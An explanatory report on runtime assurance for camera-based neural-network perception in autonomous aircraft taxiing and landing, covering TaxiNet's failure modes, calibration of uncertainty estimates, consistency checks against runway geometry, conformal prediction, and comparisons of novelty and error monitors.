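# Using confidence estimates from learned perception to reduce risk at runtime in autonomous aircraft

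## Why an aircraft needs to know when its perception may be wrong

A learned perception component is software, usually a neural network, trained on data to turn sensor input such as camera images into estimates such as position. An autonomous aircraft's controls use these estimates. The network returns an estimate for every image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and a wrong estimate has the same form as a right one. Engineers therefore add a confidence figure, a number computed during operation that indicates how far to trust a network output or a claim about the safety of the whole aircraft. When the figure is low, the aircraft can slow down, stop, break off a landing, rely on other sensors or pass control to a pilot.

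Much of the published work concerns taxiing, the movement of an aircraft on the ground under its own power. According to Boeing (2025), more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities occur in ground operations, which include taxiing. The company tested automatic taxiing in 2025 with a single-engine Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, where the pilots on board mostly kept their hands off the controls. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing's Caravan demonstrations there used machine learning and were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. A Joby Aviation Caravan taxied autonomously at a base in Hawaii in July 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (2025). AVweb's *Joby, Air Force Demonstrate Autonomous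 Caravan* reports that a safety pilot on board monitored each of those missions and never had to intervene.

Boeing's and Joby's aircraft both carried people who could take over. An aircraft with a remote pilot, or with none, needs another way to detect when its estimates are wrong.

### The Boeing taxiing system

The most closely studied example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A forward-facing camera on the right wing films the runway, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error from each image. The cross-track error is the sideways distance between the nose wheel and the runway centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's direction. According to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi,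 Denney and Pai, 2020), the network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and its input images are 360 by 200 pixels with three colour channels.

The rest of the system is conventional. A proportional-integral-derivative controller takes the two estimates and steers the aircraft back towards the centreline, calculating each correction from the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change.

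Judging whether the system works requires a precise statement of what it should do, called an assurance property. Asaadi and colleagues use the property that the true cross-track error stays below 2 m, a limit their industrial partners obtained by consulting professional pilots. The actual hazard is running off the side of the pavement, and they treat avoiding it as a separate property. Staying near the centreline makes a runway departure less likely, and an aircraft that exceeds the 2 m limit still has some room to correct before it reaches the edge.

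### How the network failed

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions under which TaxiNet went wrong. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test scenarios, runs them in a simulator and records how close each run came to breaking a requirement. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images were in the training set, so the researchers could not aim their tests at known gaps in it.

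Each run lasted 30 seconds in the X-Plane flight simulator. The researchers varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and direction. The aircraft could start up to 8 m to the side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. Boeing's requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, a little stricter than the 2 m that Asaadi and colleagues used. Since many runs began outside that limit, Fremont and colleagues counted a run as a success if the aircraft came within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and then stayed there:

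◇[0,10] □ (|cross-track error| ≤ 1.5 m)

In this notation ◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the first ten seconds" and □ means "from then on".

Of more than 4,000 runs, 55.2% met the requirement. In 9.1% the aircraft left the runway altogether.

Ordinary conditions accounted for much of this. TaxiNet consistently failed to track the centreline in the early morning, which the researchers attributed to dim light. It also veered off the runway when it started roughly 1,350 to 1,500 m along, where a crossing runway hides the centreline and the edge markings. At 8 am the system did worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it through the afternoon, and that it is far more visible in sunshine. When they reran the clear-sky scenario with shadows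 switched off in the simulator, the afternoon swings disappeared.

The shadow case deserves attention because those images were bright and sharp. A check on picture quality would have passed them.

Fremont and colleagues repeated the failing runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the steering controller was sound and the errors came from perception alone.

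They then retrained the network on training sets of the same size as the original, with these results:

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly sampled conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra emphasis on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

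Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the errors at the intersection were harder to fix. With extra emphasis on the intersection in training, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse over the rest of the runway than the other retrained versions. The researchers also took the network with the 82% success rate, added intersection images to its training set and trained it for longer, but its success rate fell to 73%.

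These figures are not accident rates, because the starting positions were deliberately demanding and the experimenters chose the mix of weather and light. Fremont and colleagues also call TaxiNet a simple prototype, never meant for deployment, and the study dates from 2020, so its percentages are weak evidence about newer networks. The pattern of errors does carry over. They clustered in particular, quite normal circumstances, and fixing errors in some conditions could reduce accuracy in others.

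### Why conventional software assurance does not settle the matter

Aviation already has a demanding industry standard for software, DO-178C, which requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers write requirements, derive tests from them, run the tests and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. If the tests never reach some of the code, a test may be missing or the program may contain a function that nobody intended.

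*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why this reasoning fails for learned components. No part of a network's code can be traced to a requirement. The code is generic arithmetic, and the numerical weights learned in training determine the network's behaviour. No weight or group of weights corresponds to an instruction such as "disregard the aircraft's own shadow". A handful of images can exercise nearly all the code, so full code coverage is little evidence of how the network will handle the next image. Cofer also judged that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, were not yet sufficient to assure learned components.

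Specifying what learned perception should do is also difficult, even before any testing. According to Collins Aerospace's Assured Autonomy project page, civil certification assumes that correct behaviour can be completely specified and verified before operation. Although engineers can state that the estimated cross-track error should match the true one, they cannot list in advance every way a centreline may look.

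The failure rate of a learned component is hard to establish. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) notes that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through operation alone would take at least about a billion flight hours. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learning components. It mentions one group that claimed in 2020 to have done so but kept the explanation of its method from wider public scrutiny. The paper concludes that a learned component acting alone might be acceptable where little depends on it, but probably not where the safety requirements are moderate or high.

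If nobody can establish before flight that the network will always behave, some of the protection has to operate during flight.

### The runtime assurance pattern

Runtime assurance is an architecture in which monitors check an untrusted function and a trusted one takes over when needed. A runtime monitor checks inputs, outputs or the aircraft's state during operation and reports problems. The fallback is the safer behaviour the aircraft then switches to.

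The reference description is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft with functions for which developers cannot produce the usual DO-178C evidence. For a taxiing aircraft, the sequence is as follows.

1. The untrusted function, here the perception network and the steering that depends on it, controls the aircraft in normal operation.
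2. An input manager checks incoming data for validity and consistency before the trusted components use them.
3. The monitor compares the function's output, or the behaviour of the aircraft, with a trigger threshold.
4. When the output or the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a fallback and signals a switch, which passes on the fallback's commands in place of the untrusted ones.
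5. The monitor may return control to the untrusted function once its behaviour has become acceptable again.

ASTM separates the trigger threshold from the predefined bounds, the limits within which the aircraft has to remain. Crossing the threshold is expected and has a planned response, but crossing a bound counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system itself, so designers have to place the threshold far enough inside the bound for the fallback to work. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), a paper from members of the working group that revised the standard, adds that wherever the untrusted function may operate, there must be a monitor able to detect its misbehaviour and a fallback able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must supply it or forbid operation there.

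The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to 1998 work by Seto and others on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, dependable controller guards against faults in a more capable one. Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 with the motto of using "simplicity to control complexity". A 2013 US Air Force Research Laboratory study called it run time assurance, and ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017.

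Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which the untrusted function was the human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

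That system acted before any limit had been broken, and it had to. Hobbs and colleagues show with a car approaching a wall why a state can satisfy every limit and already be unsafe. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest available braking. The car can stop in time only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A car that exceeds this speed will hit the wall whatever the driver does, even if it has not touched the wall yet. Similarly, an aircraft that is 1.9 m from the centreline and pointing outwards is within a 2 m limit but may be unable to stay within it.

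### From reporting a violation to acting on confidence

The guarantees in this line of work assume that the safety mechanism receives the true state of the system, which it may not when perception fails. In the basic formulation that Hobbs and colleagues use, the state is an input to the safety mechanism, which works the same however complicated the primary controller is. The F-16's height and speed did not depend on what the pilot perceived, but a taxiing aircraft that steers by camera gets its position from the same network whose errors the monitor needs to catch. If the aircraft is 3 m from the centreline and a shadow leads the network to estimate 0.5 m, a monitor that compares the estimate with a 2 m limit will not raise an alert.

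Designers can also use monitors to detect when perception may be wrong. Cofer lists monitors that check whether the input belongs to a region where the network performs poorly, look for unusual activation patterns inside the network, test its outputs for consistency, or measure the safety property directly, such as the aircraft's position on the runway. Each monitor must itself be trusted, and Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. Fenn and colleagues are more doubtful, because many detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, are themselves built with machine learning. An input that resembles the training data but still produces a large error is harder to catch, because nobody knew of it when specifying the monitor.

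Fenn and colleagues also base their objection on aviation's assurance levels, which grade development rigour from A, for the most critical functions, to E. If the monitor, switch and fallback have to meet level A, current practice still requires the network to meet level C. It also requires correct detection of every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions, and proof that no such failure can disable the monitor. They think isolating the components could provide that proof, but find it unclear whether a learned function can satisfy the other requirements. The pattern is well established for aircraft in general, but its value for learned perception depends on how good the monitoring is.

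A confidence figure addresses part of the problem, since it can express doubt about the aircraft's position while the estimate itself looks normal. Asaadi and colleagues propose a figure for the whole aircraft, the assurance measure, which is the probability, computed during operation, that an assurance property holds now or will hold over a short time ahead. For the taxiing system it is

Pr(|true cross-track error| < 2 m)

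They distinguish the assurance measure from an ordinary monitor, which evaluates a property of the system, typically in its current state, and may only indicate that the aircraft has already crossed a limit. The assurance measure quantifies confidence in what is known about that property. It can combine several sources of information, including monitors, and can make predictions, which leaves time to act.

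A confidence figure has no effect until a component called the contingency manager turns it into a command. The manager takes in confidence figures and monitor outputs and selects an action. In the system that Asaadi and colleagues worked on, it could command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Other aircraft and phases of flight add options such as a handover, in which the automation transfers control to an onboard or remote pilot. ASTM also allows a person to serve as the fallback.

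At each moment, the system must therefore use the confidence figure to decide whether the aircraft should continue, change its mode of operation or hand over control. This decision can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an intervention when the assurance property holds, and it may leave an aircraft standing on an active runway, where it obstructs others. A missed violation is a failure to intervene when the property does not hold, and it can end with the aircraft off the pavement. For a given confidence figure, a more cautious setting reduces missed violations but causes more false alarms.

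## Getting a confidence figure from the perception network and checking it

A contingency manager can choose well only if the confidence figure it receives is informative. Engineers use "confidence" for at least four quantities, which are calculated differently and fail in different circumstances.

### Four kinds of confidence figure

The easiest confidence figure to obtain is the network's raw score. An object detector that looks for a runway in a camera image draws a box around each candidate, gives it a score between 0 and 1, and drops candidates below a cut-off. The score helps to rank candidates, but it does not measure how far a predicted runway corner lies from its true position. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) point this out in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* for YOLO-Pose, a family of fast detectors that locate an object's key points, such as the four corners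 of a runway. One score covers the whole object, so a runway can score 0.98 even when one of its predicted corners is 20 pixels off.

A predicted error distribution gives the likely size of the error in units that the rest of the aircraft can use. For example, it might place a runway corner at column 112 with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The network can produce the distribution as an extra output, or a separate statistical model can learn it from images with known true values. Engineers can also train several networks and measure how far they disagree. The predicted distribution can be wider for a distant runway, which is harder to locate than a near one. Because the distribution is itself learned, it may be as wrong on unfamiliar images as the estimate it describes.

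A novelty score measures how much an input differs from the training data, so it can flag fog for a network trained in clear weather. However, it misses errors on images that resemble the training data, and it also flags unusual images that the network handles correctly.

A consistency check compares the network's output with other information, such as the surveyed length of the runway, another sensor's reading or the previous frame. It can catch a confident mistake whether or not the image resembles the training data, but only if the mistake contradicts that information.

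*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that look only at the input, and so can run before the network does, from those that use the network's internal activations or its output. Many published "novelty detectors" are of the second kind. When one of them raises an alarm, nobody can tell whether the image was unusual or the network misread an ordinary one.

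### Calibration and sharpness

A predicted distribution makes a claim that engineers can test against data. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: events given 90% happen 90% of the time. For a quantity such as a corner position, the test covers every probability level ρ between 0 and 1. If *q*(ρ) is the value below which the forecast puts a probability of ρ, then calibration requires

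Pr(true value ≤ *q*(ρ)) ≈ ρ

If the errors are normally distributed, about 68% should fall within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within two. If fewer do, the forecast is overconfident.

A calibrated forecast may still be useless. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every day. The forecast is calibrated if that number matches the yearly share of rainy days. In the taxiing case, suppose the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline in 90% of images. A monitor that outputs 90% for every image is calibrated, but the contingency manager would receive the same number whether the aircraft was on the centreline or at the edge of the pavement.

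Such a forecast lacks sharpness, the narrowness of the predicted distributions. Valentin and colleagues measure it by the predicted standard deviation. Sharpness is useful only if the forecast is also calibrated, since a narrow forecast that is wrong does more harm than a wide one.

Klushyn and colleagues test whether an uncertainty forecast is informative by sorting predictions by their stated uncertainty, dividing them into groups and comparing the predicted variance in each group with the actual squared errors. If the forecast is informative, errors should be larger in the groups with higher predicted variance. Averaging over all images can also hide faults that cancel out. TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning, so a forecast of its error could be overconfident at dawn and underconfident at noon but still look calibrated over the whole day.

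### Modelling the taxiing network's error

In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) describe a way to obtain an error distribution for the taxiing network without altering the network. The work dates from 2019, a year before the same team's paper on assurance for the whole aircraft. They treat the network as a sensor and model its error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs produce similar errors. For each new input, the model returns a normal distribution over the possible errors.

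1. Run the trained network on simulated images and record its error on each, using the true cross-track error from the simulator.
2. Take the activations of the network's first fully connected layer, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and shorten the list with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. Group the images by similarity with a clustering method and select a sample of them to train the Gaussian process.
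4. In operation, compare the features of each new image with those of the stored sample and calculate the distribution of the error.

For a new image *x*, stored images *X* and their recorded errors *E*, the standard formulas are

mean = *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ *E*

variance = *k*(*x*, *x*) − *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ *k*(*X*, *x*)

Here *k* is a covariance function, which is high for images with similar features and low for dissimilar ones, and *K* is the table of its values for every pair of stored images.

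With a single stored image, the formulas reduce to a mean of *ce* and a variance of *s*²(1 − *c*²), where *e* is the network's error on that image, *s* is the standard deviation of errors before any data come in, and *c* is the correlation between the stored image and the new one. If the images are identical, *c* is 1 and no uncertainty remains. At *c* = 0.9, the standard deviation is 44% of *s*. If the images have nothing in common, *c* is 0 and the standard deviation returns to *s*. The variance therefore also measures how novel the new image is.

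The distribution also gives the probability that the error is within any chosen limit. For example, if the model predicts an error of 0.3 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, there is about a 91% probability that the true error is below 1 m in either direction. Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement to apply, so they reported the distribution itself.

They trained the taxiing network on images taken at noon in clear weather. They then ran it on 5,600 images taken at noon in clear and overcast weather, and used 600 of these to train the Gaussian process. On other images from the same two conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 91% within two. A normal distribution implies 68% and 95%, so large errors were somewhat more common than predicted.

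Asaadi and colleagues also tested foggy conditions at noon and clear conditions at 6 pm, neither of which had been used to train the network or the Gaussian process. The predicted standard deviations were noticeably larger, which suggests that the model could be used to detect unfamiliar conditions. But the standard deviation was also abnormally large for roughly the first 350 images of a run at clear noon, a familiar condition, and some of the actual errors lay outside even the two-standard-deviation band. The researchers suspect that their 600 samples covered that part of the run too sparsely.

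Gaussian processes scale poorly to inputs with many dimensions, and each of the taxiing network's images contains 216,000 numbers, so the researchers used a short list of features. Exact calculation also requires inverting *K*, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of stored images, so ten times as many images take about a thousand times as much computation.

The error model depends partly on the network it is supposed to check, because it uses the network's own features. If the network assigns similar features to two very different images, the Gaussian process cannot distinguish them either. Principal component analysis may also discard a feature that matters.

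### Predicting the error of each runway corner

In camera-based landing, the network itself can output the error distribution. Valentin and colleagues trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway during the approach and to output the uncertainty of each location. A second step calculates the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from the corners.

The training images come from LARD, a public dataset for runway detection. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version took its synthetic images from Google Earth Studio and covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The first version also includes manually labelled images from real landings. The second version has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports, from three satellite-image services and two flight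 simulators. Both versions assume optimal weather, so results on them provide little evidence about performance in fog, in rain or at night.

Valentin and colleagues used the first version, with 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images. For each corner, their network assigns weights that add up to one to the cells of a coarse grid laid over the image. The estimated position is the weighted average of the cell positions, so even a coarse grid can give a position to a fraction of a pixel. An additional layer outputs a horizontal and a vertical variance for each corner.

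No one can label an image with its "true uncertainty", so the network has to learn the variances from its errors. It does so by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that is low when the predicted distribution gave a high probability to what occurred. For one coordinate with error *r* and predicted standard deviation σ, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

*r*²/(2σ²) + ln σ

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalises a large σ. For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 if the network predicted a σ of 1, about 1.2 for a σ of 2 and about 1.5 for a σ of 4. Over many similar images, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so training favours accurate uncertainty estimates.

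In the second term, the paper omits the factor of one half that turns ln σ² into ln σ. Minimising the printed version would give variances half as large as they should be. The omission is probably a misprint, because standard deviations from that version would need widening by at least 41%, much more than Valentin and colleagues found necessary.

They tested three standard image networks, each with the weighted-average output and with a conventional output layer. The weighted average gave mean errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 for the conventional layer. All models processed between 30 and 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The calibration tests used the network with the 0.80-pixel error. Its typical predicted standard deviation was about 1 pixel, and its predictions were close to calibrated but slightly overconfident. Increasing every standard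 deviation by roughly 20% would have fully calibrated the predictions on the validation images.

Two features of the experiment probably make these results look better than they should. The researchers cropped each image to a 224 by 224 pixel section that was certain to contain the whole runway. An aircraft would need a detector to find the runway first, and that detector could fail. They also say they split the images randomly into training and validation sets, and do not mention keeping all images of a runway in the same set. Dario and colleagues warn that images of the same runway are so similar that a random split leaks information between the sets, and they split their own data by runway. Bougacha and colleagues split theirs by airport for the same reason. The 20% correction may therefore be too small for a runway the network has never seen.

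### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

The network may predict low uncertainty even when it is badly wrong on images unlike its training data, so Valentin and colleagues add a consistency check from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver calculates four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error. With signals from more than four satellites, it can test whether they are all consistent with one position. If they aren't, at least one signal is faulty.

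Runway corners can replace the satellites because surveys give the corners' positions on the ground. The check has four steps.

1. Find the pose that best explains the predicted corners. The fit minimises the sum of squared distances between the predicted corners and the places where the surveyed corners would appear from that pose, with each distance divided by its predicted standard deviation. A corner with a standard deviation of 2 pixels thus counts a quarter as much as one with 1 pixel.
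2. Project the surveyed corners back into the image from the fitted pose.
3. Take the remaining differences, called residuals, divide them by the predicted standard deviations, square them and add them up. The sum is the test statistic *s*.
4. Reject the set of corners if *s* is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Four corners with two coordinates each give 8 measurements. The pose has 6 unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, so 2 degrees of freedom remain. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, *s* has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the probability of a value above *s* by chance is

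exp(−*s*/2)

For a false-alarm rate of 0.001, this tail probability, exp(−*s*/2), must equal 0.001, which gives a threshold of *s* = 13.8. The system rejects corners whose statistic is above the threshold and accepts the rest.

The paper's text correctly describes raising an alarm when the statistic *s* exceeds a threshold, but its printed algorithm calculates the chi-squared density at *s* and rejects when that density exceeds a threshold. With 2 degrees of freedom, the density is highest at *s* = 0, so the printed rule would reject the corners that fit best.

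#### What miscalibration does to the test

The threshold is only right if the predicted standard deviations are. Suppose the true errors are 1.2 times as large as predicted, about the discrepancy that Valentin and colleagues found. Every statistic is then larger by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44, and the false-alarm rate becomes

exp(−13.8/(2 × 1.44)) ≈ 0.008

At 30 images a second, the average time between false alarms falls from about 33 seconds to about 4.

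Widening the predictions by 20% restores the intended rate but divides the statistic of a real fault by 1.44. A fault that had produced a value of 18 would now produce 12.5 and go undetected. The paper recommends slight underconfidence because, it says, this keeps the test sensitive to faults. That conflicts with its earlier explanation that predictions wider than the true errors make the test less sensitive.

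#### The 184 m fault

The researchers tested the check on an image in which their network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m closer than its true position. No pose of the aircraft can make a runway of known length look like that, so the fit left large residuals. They then simulated the same error for all the validation images and compared the statistics with those of the unaltered predictions.

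The unaltered statistics closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve, and the faulty ones were clearly separate. This is good evidence that the check works for large errors at one end of the runway. The paper plots the separation but does not report a detection rate or the smallest error the check could detect.

#### Errors that fit the runway

The check can only detect errors that a change of pose cannot account for. The 8 measurements can be wrong in 8 independent ways, and to a first approximation a change of pose can account for 6 of them. If the corner errors are independent and match their predicted sizes, on average three quarters of the total squared error, measured in predicted standard deviations, goes into the pose estimate and a quarter remains in the residuals.

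Correlated errors are harder to detect. If all four corners move a few pixels to the left, a slight turn of the aircraft explains the shift almost perfectly. If they all move outwards from the centre, a shorter distance to the runway explains it. In both cases the statistic stays low even though the estimated pose is wrong. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as errors become more correlated, and that it can miss perfectly correlated errors entirely.

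Errors of this kind have ordinary causes. A camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle shifts every corner together. At an airport with two parallel runways of the same size, a network that locates the wrong one would return four corners that fit the known dimensions exactly. The first version of LARD contains no such case because its airports each have a single runway. More key points, such as painted markings, would add degrees of freedom but would not help against an error that moves all the points together.

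### Adding uncertainty to a finished detector

An operator may be reluctant to retrain a tested detector, because retraining could change its estimates and require validating it again. Klushyn and colleagues therefore leave the YOLO-Pose network unchanged and attach a small part that predicts the spread of errors around its estimates. For each key point, this part outputs a 2 by 2 matrix that describes an ellipse of likely positions and can represent correlated horizontal and vertical errors. In their tests, it added 4 to 16% to the computation.

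They train the additional part with the same kind of likelihood loss as Valentin and colleagues, but give more weight to detections that the system is likely to keep in operation and to small objects, for which uncertainty estimates tend to be poorer. The extra weight on small objects matters in landing because the runway grows from a few pixels to a large part of the image. After training, they rescale the predicted uncertainties using a separate set of images, since errors in operation are usually larger than those in training.

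The choice of distribution turned out to matter. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs in which the key points are people's joints, errors had heavy tails, meaning that very large ones were more frequent than a normal distribution allows. The researchers compared a normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. These are the results for one of the larger networks, where lower values are better:

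| Version | Average gap between stated and observed coverage | Relative gap between predicted and actual error size |
|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 2.5 percentage points | 15% |
| Rescaled, normal distribution | 6.0 percentage points | 8% |
| Rescaled, Student-t distribution | 0.2 percentage points | 8% |

Rescaling the normal distribution brought the predicted sizes closer to the real ones but made the coverage worse, so an engineer who checked only one measure would have been wrong about the other.

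The normal distribution fitted much better on the researchers' internal landing images than on COCO. They attribute this to the simpler geometry of runways, which vary less in appearance than people and are seldom partly hidden. The normal distribution also suits the navigation filter, which combines the camera's estimates with those from other sensors and weights each by its reported uncertainty.

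Calibration got worse when the researchers converted the corner uncertainties into an uncertainty in the aircraft's position. The conversion treats the geometry as locally linear, which is inaccurate at long range, and it assumes that the camera's properties and mounting are known exactly. The position uncertainty may therefore be unreliable even when the corner uncertainties, measured in pixels, are well calibrated.

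In the second result, from a landing in fog at Charlotte Douglas airport, the detector failed in several frames and the predicted uncertainties did not consistently increase. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that uncertainties learned from familiar images do not carry over to unfamiliar ones, and that a navigation filter using them in fog would give the camera too much weight. They call for a separate mechanism to detect such conditions.

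### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the errors on a set of calibration images to draw a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Unlike the methods of Valentin and Klushyn, it does not assume a shape for the error distribution.

1. Collect *n* labelled images that played no part in training the network.
2. Give each a score for how wrong the network was, for example the corner error divided by its predicted standard deviation.
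3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new image, draw the region that contains every position with a score no higher than that.

With 999 calibration images and a miss rate of 10%, the rank is 900. If the 900th score is 2.4, the region around each new corner extends 2.4 predicted standard deviations.

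The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Together, the new image and the 999 calibration images have 1,000 scores. If the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor or its predicted standard deviations are wrong, but the regions then become large.

The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. This holds for images drawn independently under fixed conditions, but it often fails in flight. Consecutive frames resemble each other and show the runway getting closer, and fog that was absent from the calibration set changes the conditions. If the aircraft responds to the confidence figure, it also changes which images it records next.

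Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all images. If a tenth of them are hazy, a region could contain the true corner in 94% of the clear images and only 50% of the hazy ones and still reach about 90% overall. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.001 takes at least 999 calibration images, and a rate of one in a billion takes about a billion, so conformal prediction does not avoid the difficulty of showing that failures are extremely rare.

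*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to YOLO runway detectors to quantify the uncertainty in a runway's location. Its authors used the LARD dataset, which has real photographs only in its test set. Margins calibrated on the synthetic images alone would not be guaranteed to hold for a real camera.

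### Detecting errors or detecting novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge monitors by whether they catch errors, not by whether they detect novelty. An ideal monitor would accept every input on which the network is correct and reject all others. An ideal novelty detector, which the fog at Charlotte seems to call for, would instead accept every input that resembles the training data. It would let through errors on familiar inputs, which endangers the aircraft, and reject unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly, which makes the system less available.

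The line between images that resemble the training data and images that don't is also arbitrary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Nothing in the photographs determines at which step they cross that line.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector, which they could do because they knew which test images were familiar and which were not. They tested it with two types of image classifier and 27 test sets that mixed familiar and unfamiliar images. Some sets contained objects of a kind the classifier had never learned, so it was always wrong about them. Even on those sets, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The results were worse for images with altered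 brightness or blur and for images deliberately manipulated to cause errors. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether the researchers scored them on detecting novelty or detecting errors.

The percentages come from small photographs of everyday objects and house numbers, so they do not apply to runways. The distinction still matters for runways, as shown by the errors that afternoon shadows caused in TaxiNet.

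One reply is that a monitor can check for novelty without ground truth. In flight, nobody knows the runway's true position, so no monitor can observe an error directly. A novelty monitor needs only the image and the training data. An error monitor has to infer the error from signs such as the network's internal activations, and the disturbance that misleads the network may distort those too. Guérin and colleagues can answer that their argument concerns evaluation, which uses labelled images before deployment, and that a monitor chosen this way needs no ground truth in flight either. However, the labelled images cover only conditions that somebody thought to include.

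Dario and colleagues tested both positions on runway images. They trained a small YOLO detector on LARD and counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box whose overlap with the true one was less than 70% of their combined area. Their novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. Their error monitor compared the network's activations with those from correct detections in training. They tried both monitors on 2,212 ordinary test images and on artificially degraded copies. The table gives percentages of all images in each row, and "errors accepted" are errors that the monitor let through.

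| Images | Errors without a monitor | Novelty monitor: images rejected | Novelty monitor: errors accepted | Error monitor: images rejected | Error monitor: errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 19.1 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| Mild noise | 31.9 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 28.0 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 94.7 | 1.2 | 17.0 | 21.3 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 19.4 | 32.7 | 17.0 | 32.6 |

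The results on ordinary images support Guérin and colleagues. About 21% of the images that the novelty monitor rejected contained an error, compared with 20% of all images, so rejecting images at random would have worked almost as well. Of the images that the error monitor rejected, 38% contained an error.

The result reversed with noise and fog. The novelty monitor removed nearly all the errors, but only by rejecting nearly every image, including the roughly 70% on which the detector was correct. It detected the change in conditions but did not separate good detections from bad ones. The error monitor missed most of the errors. In mild noise, the images it rejected were less likely to contain an error than those it accepted, which supports the concern that a disturbance can distort the activations too. Neither monitor worked on frosted blur, probably in part because the blur changed the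 four image properties too little for the novelty monitor to detect.

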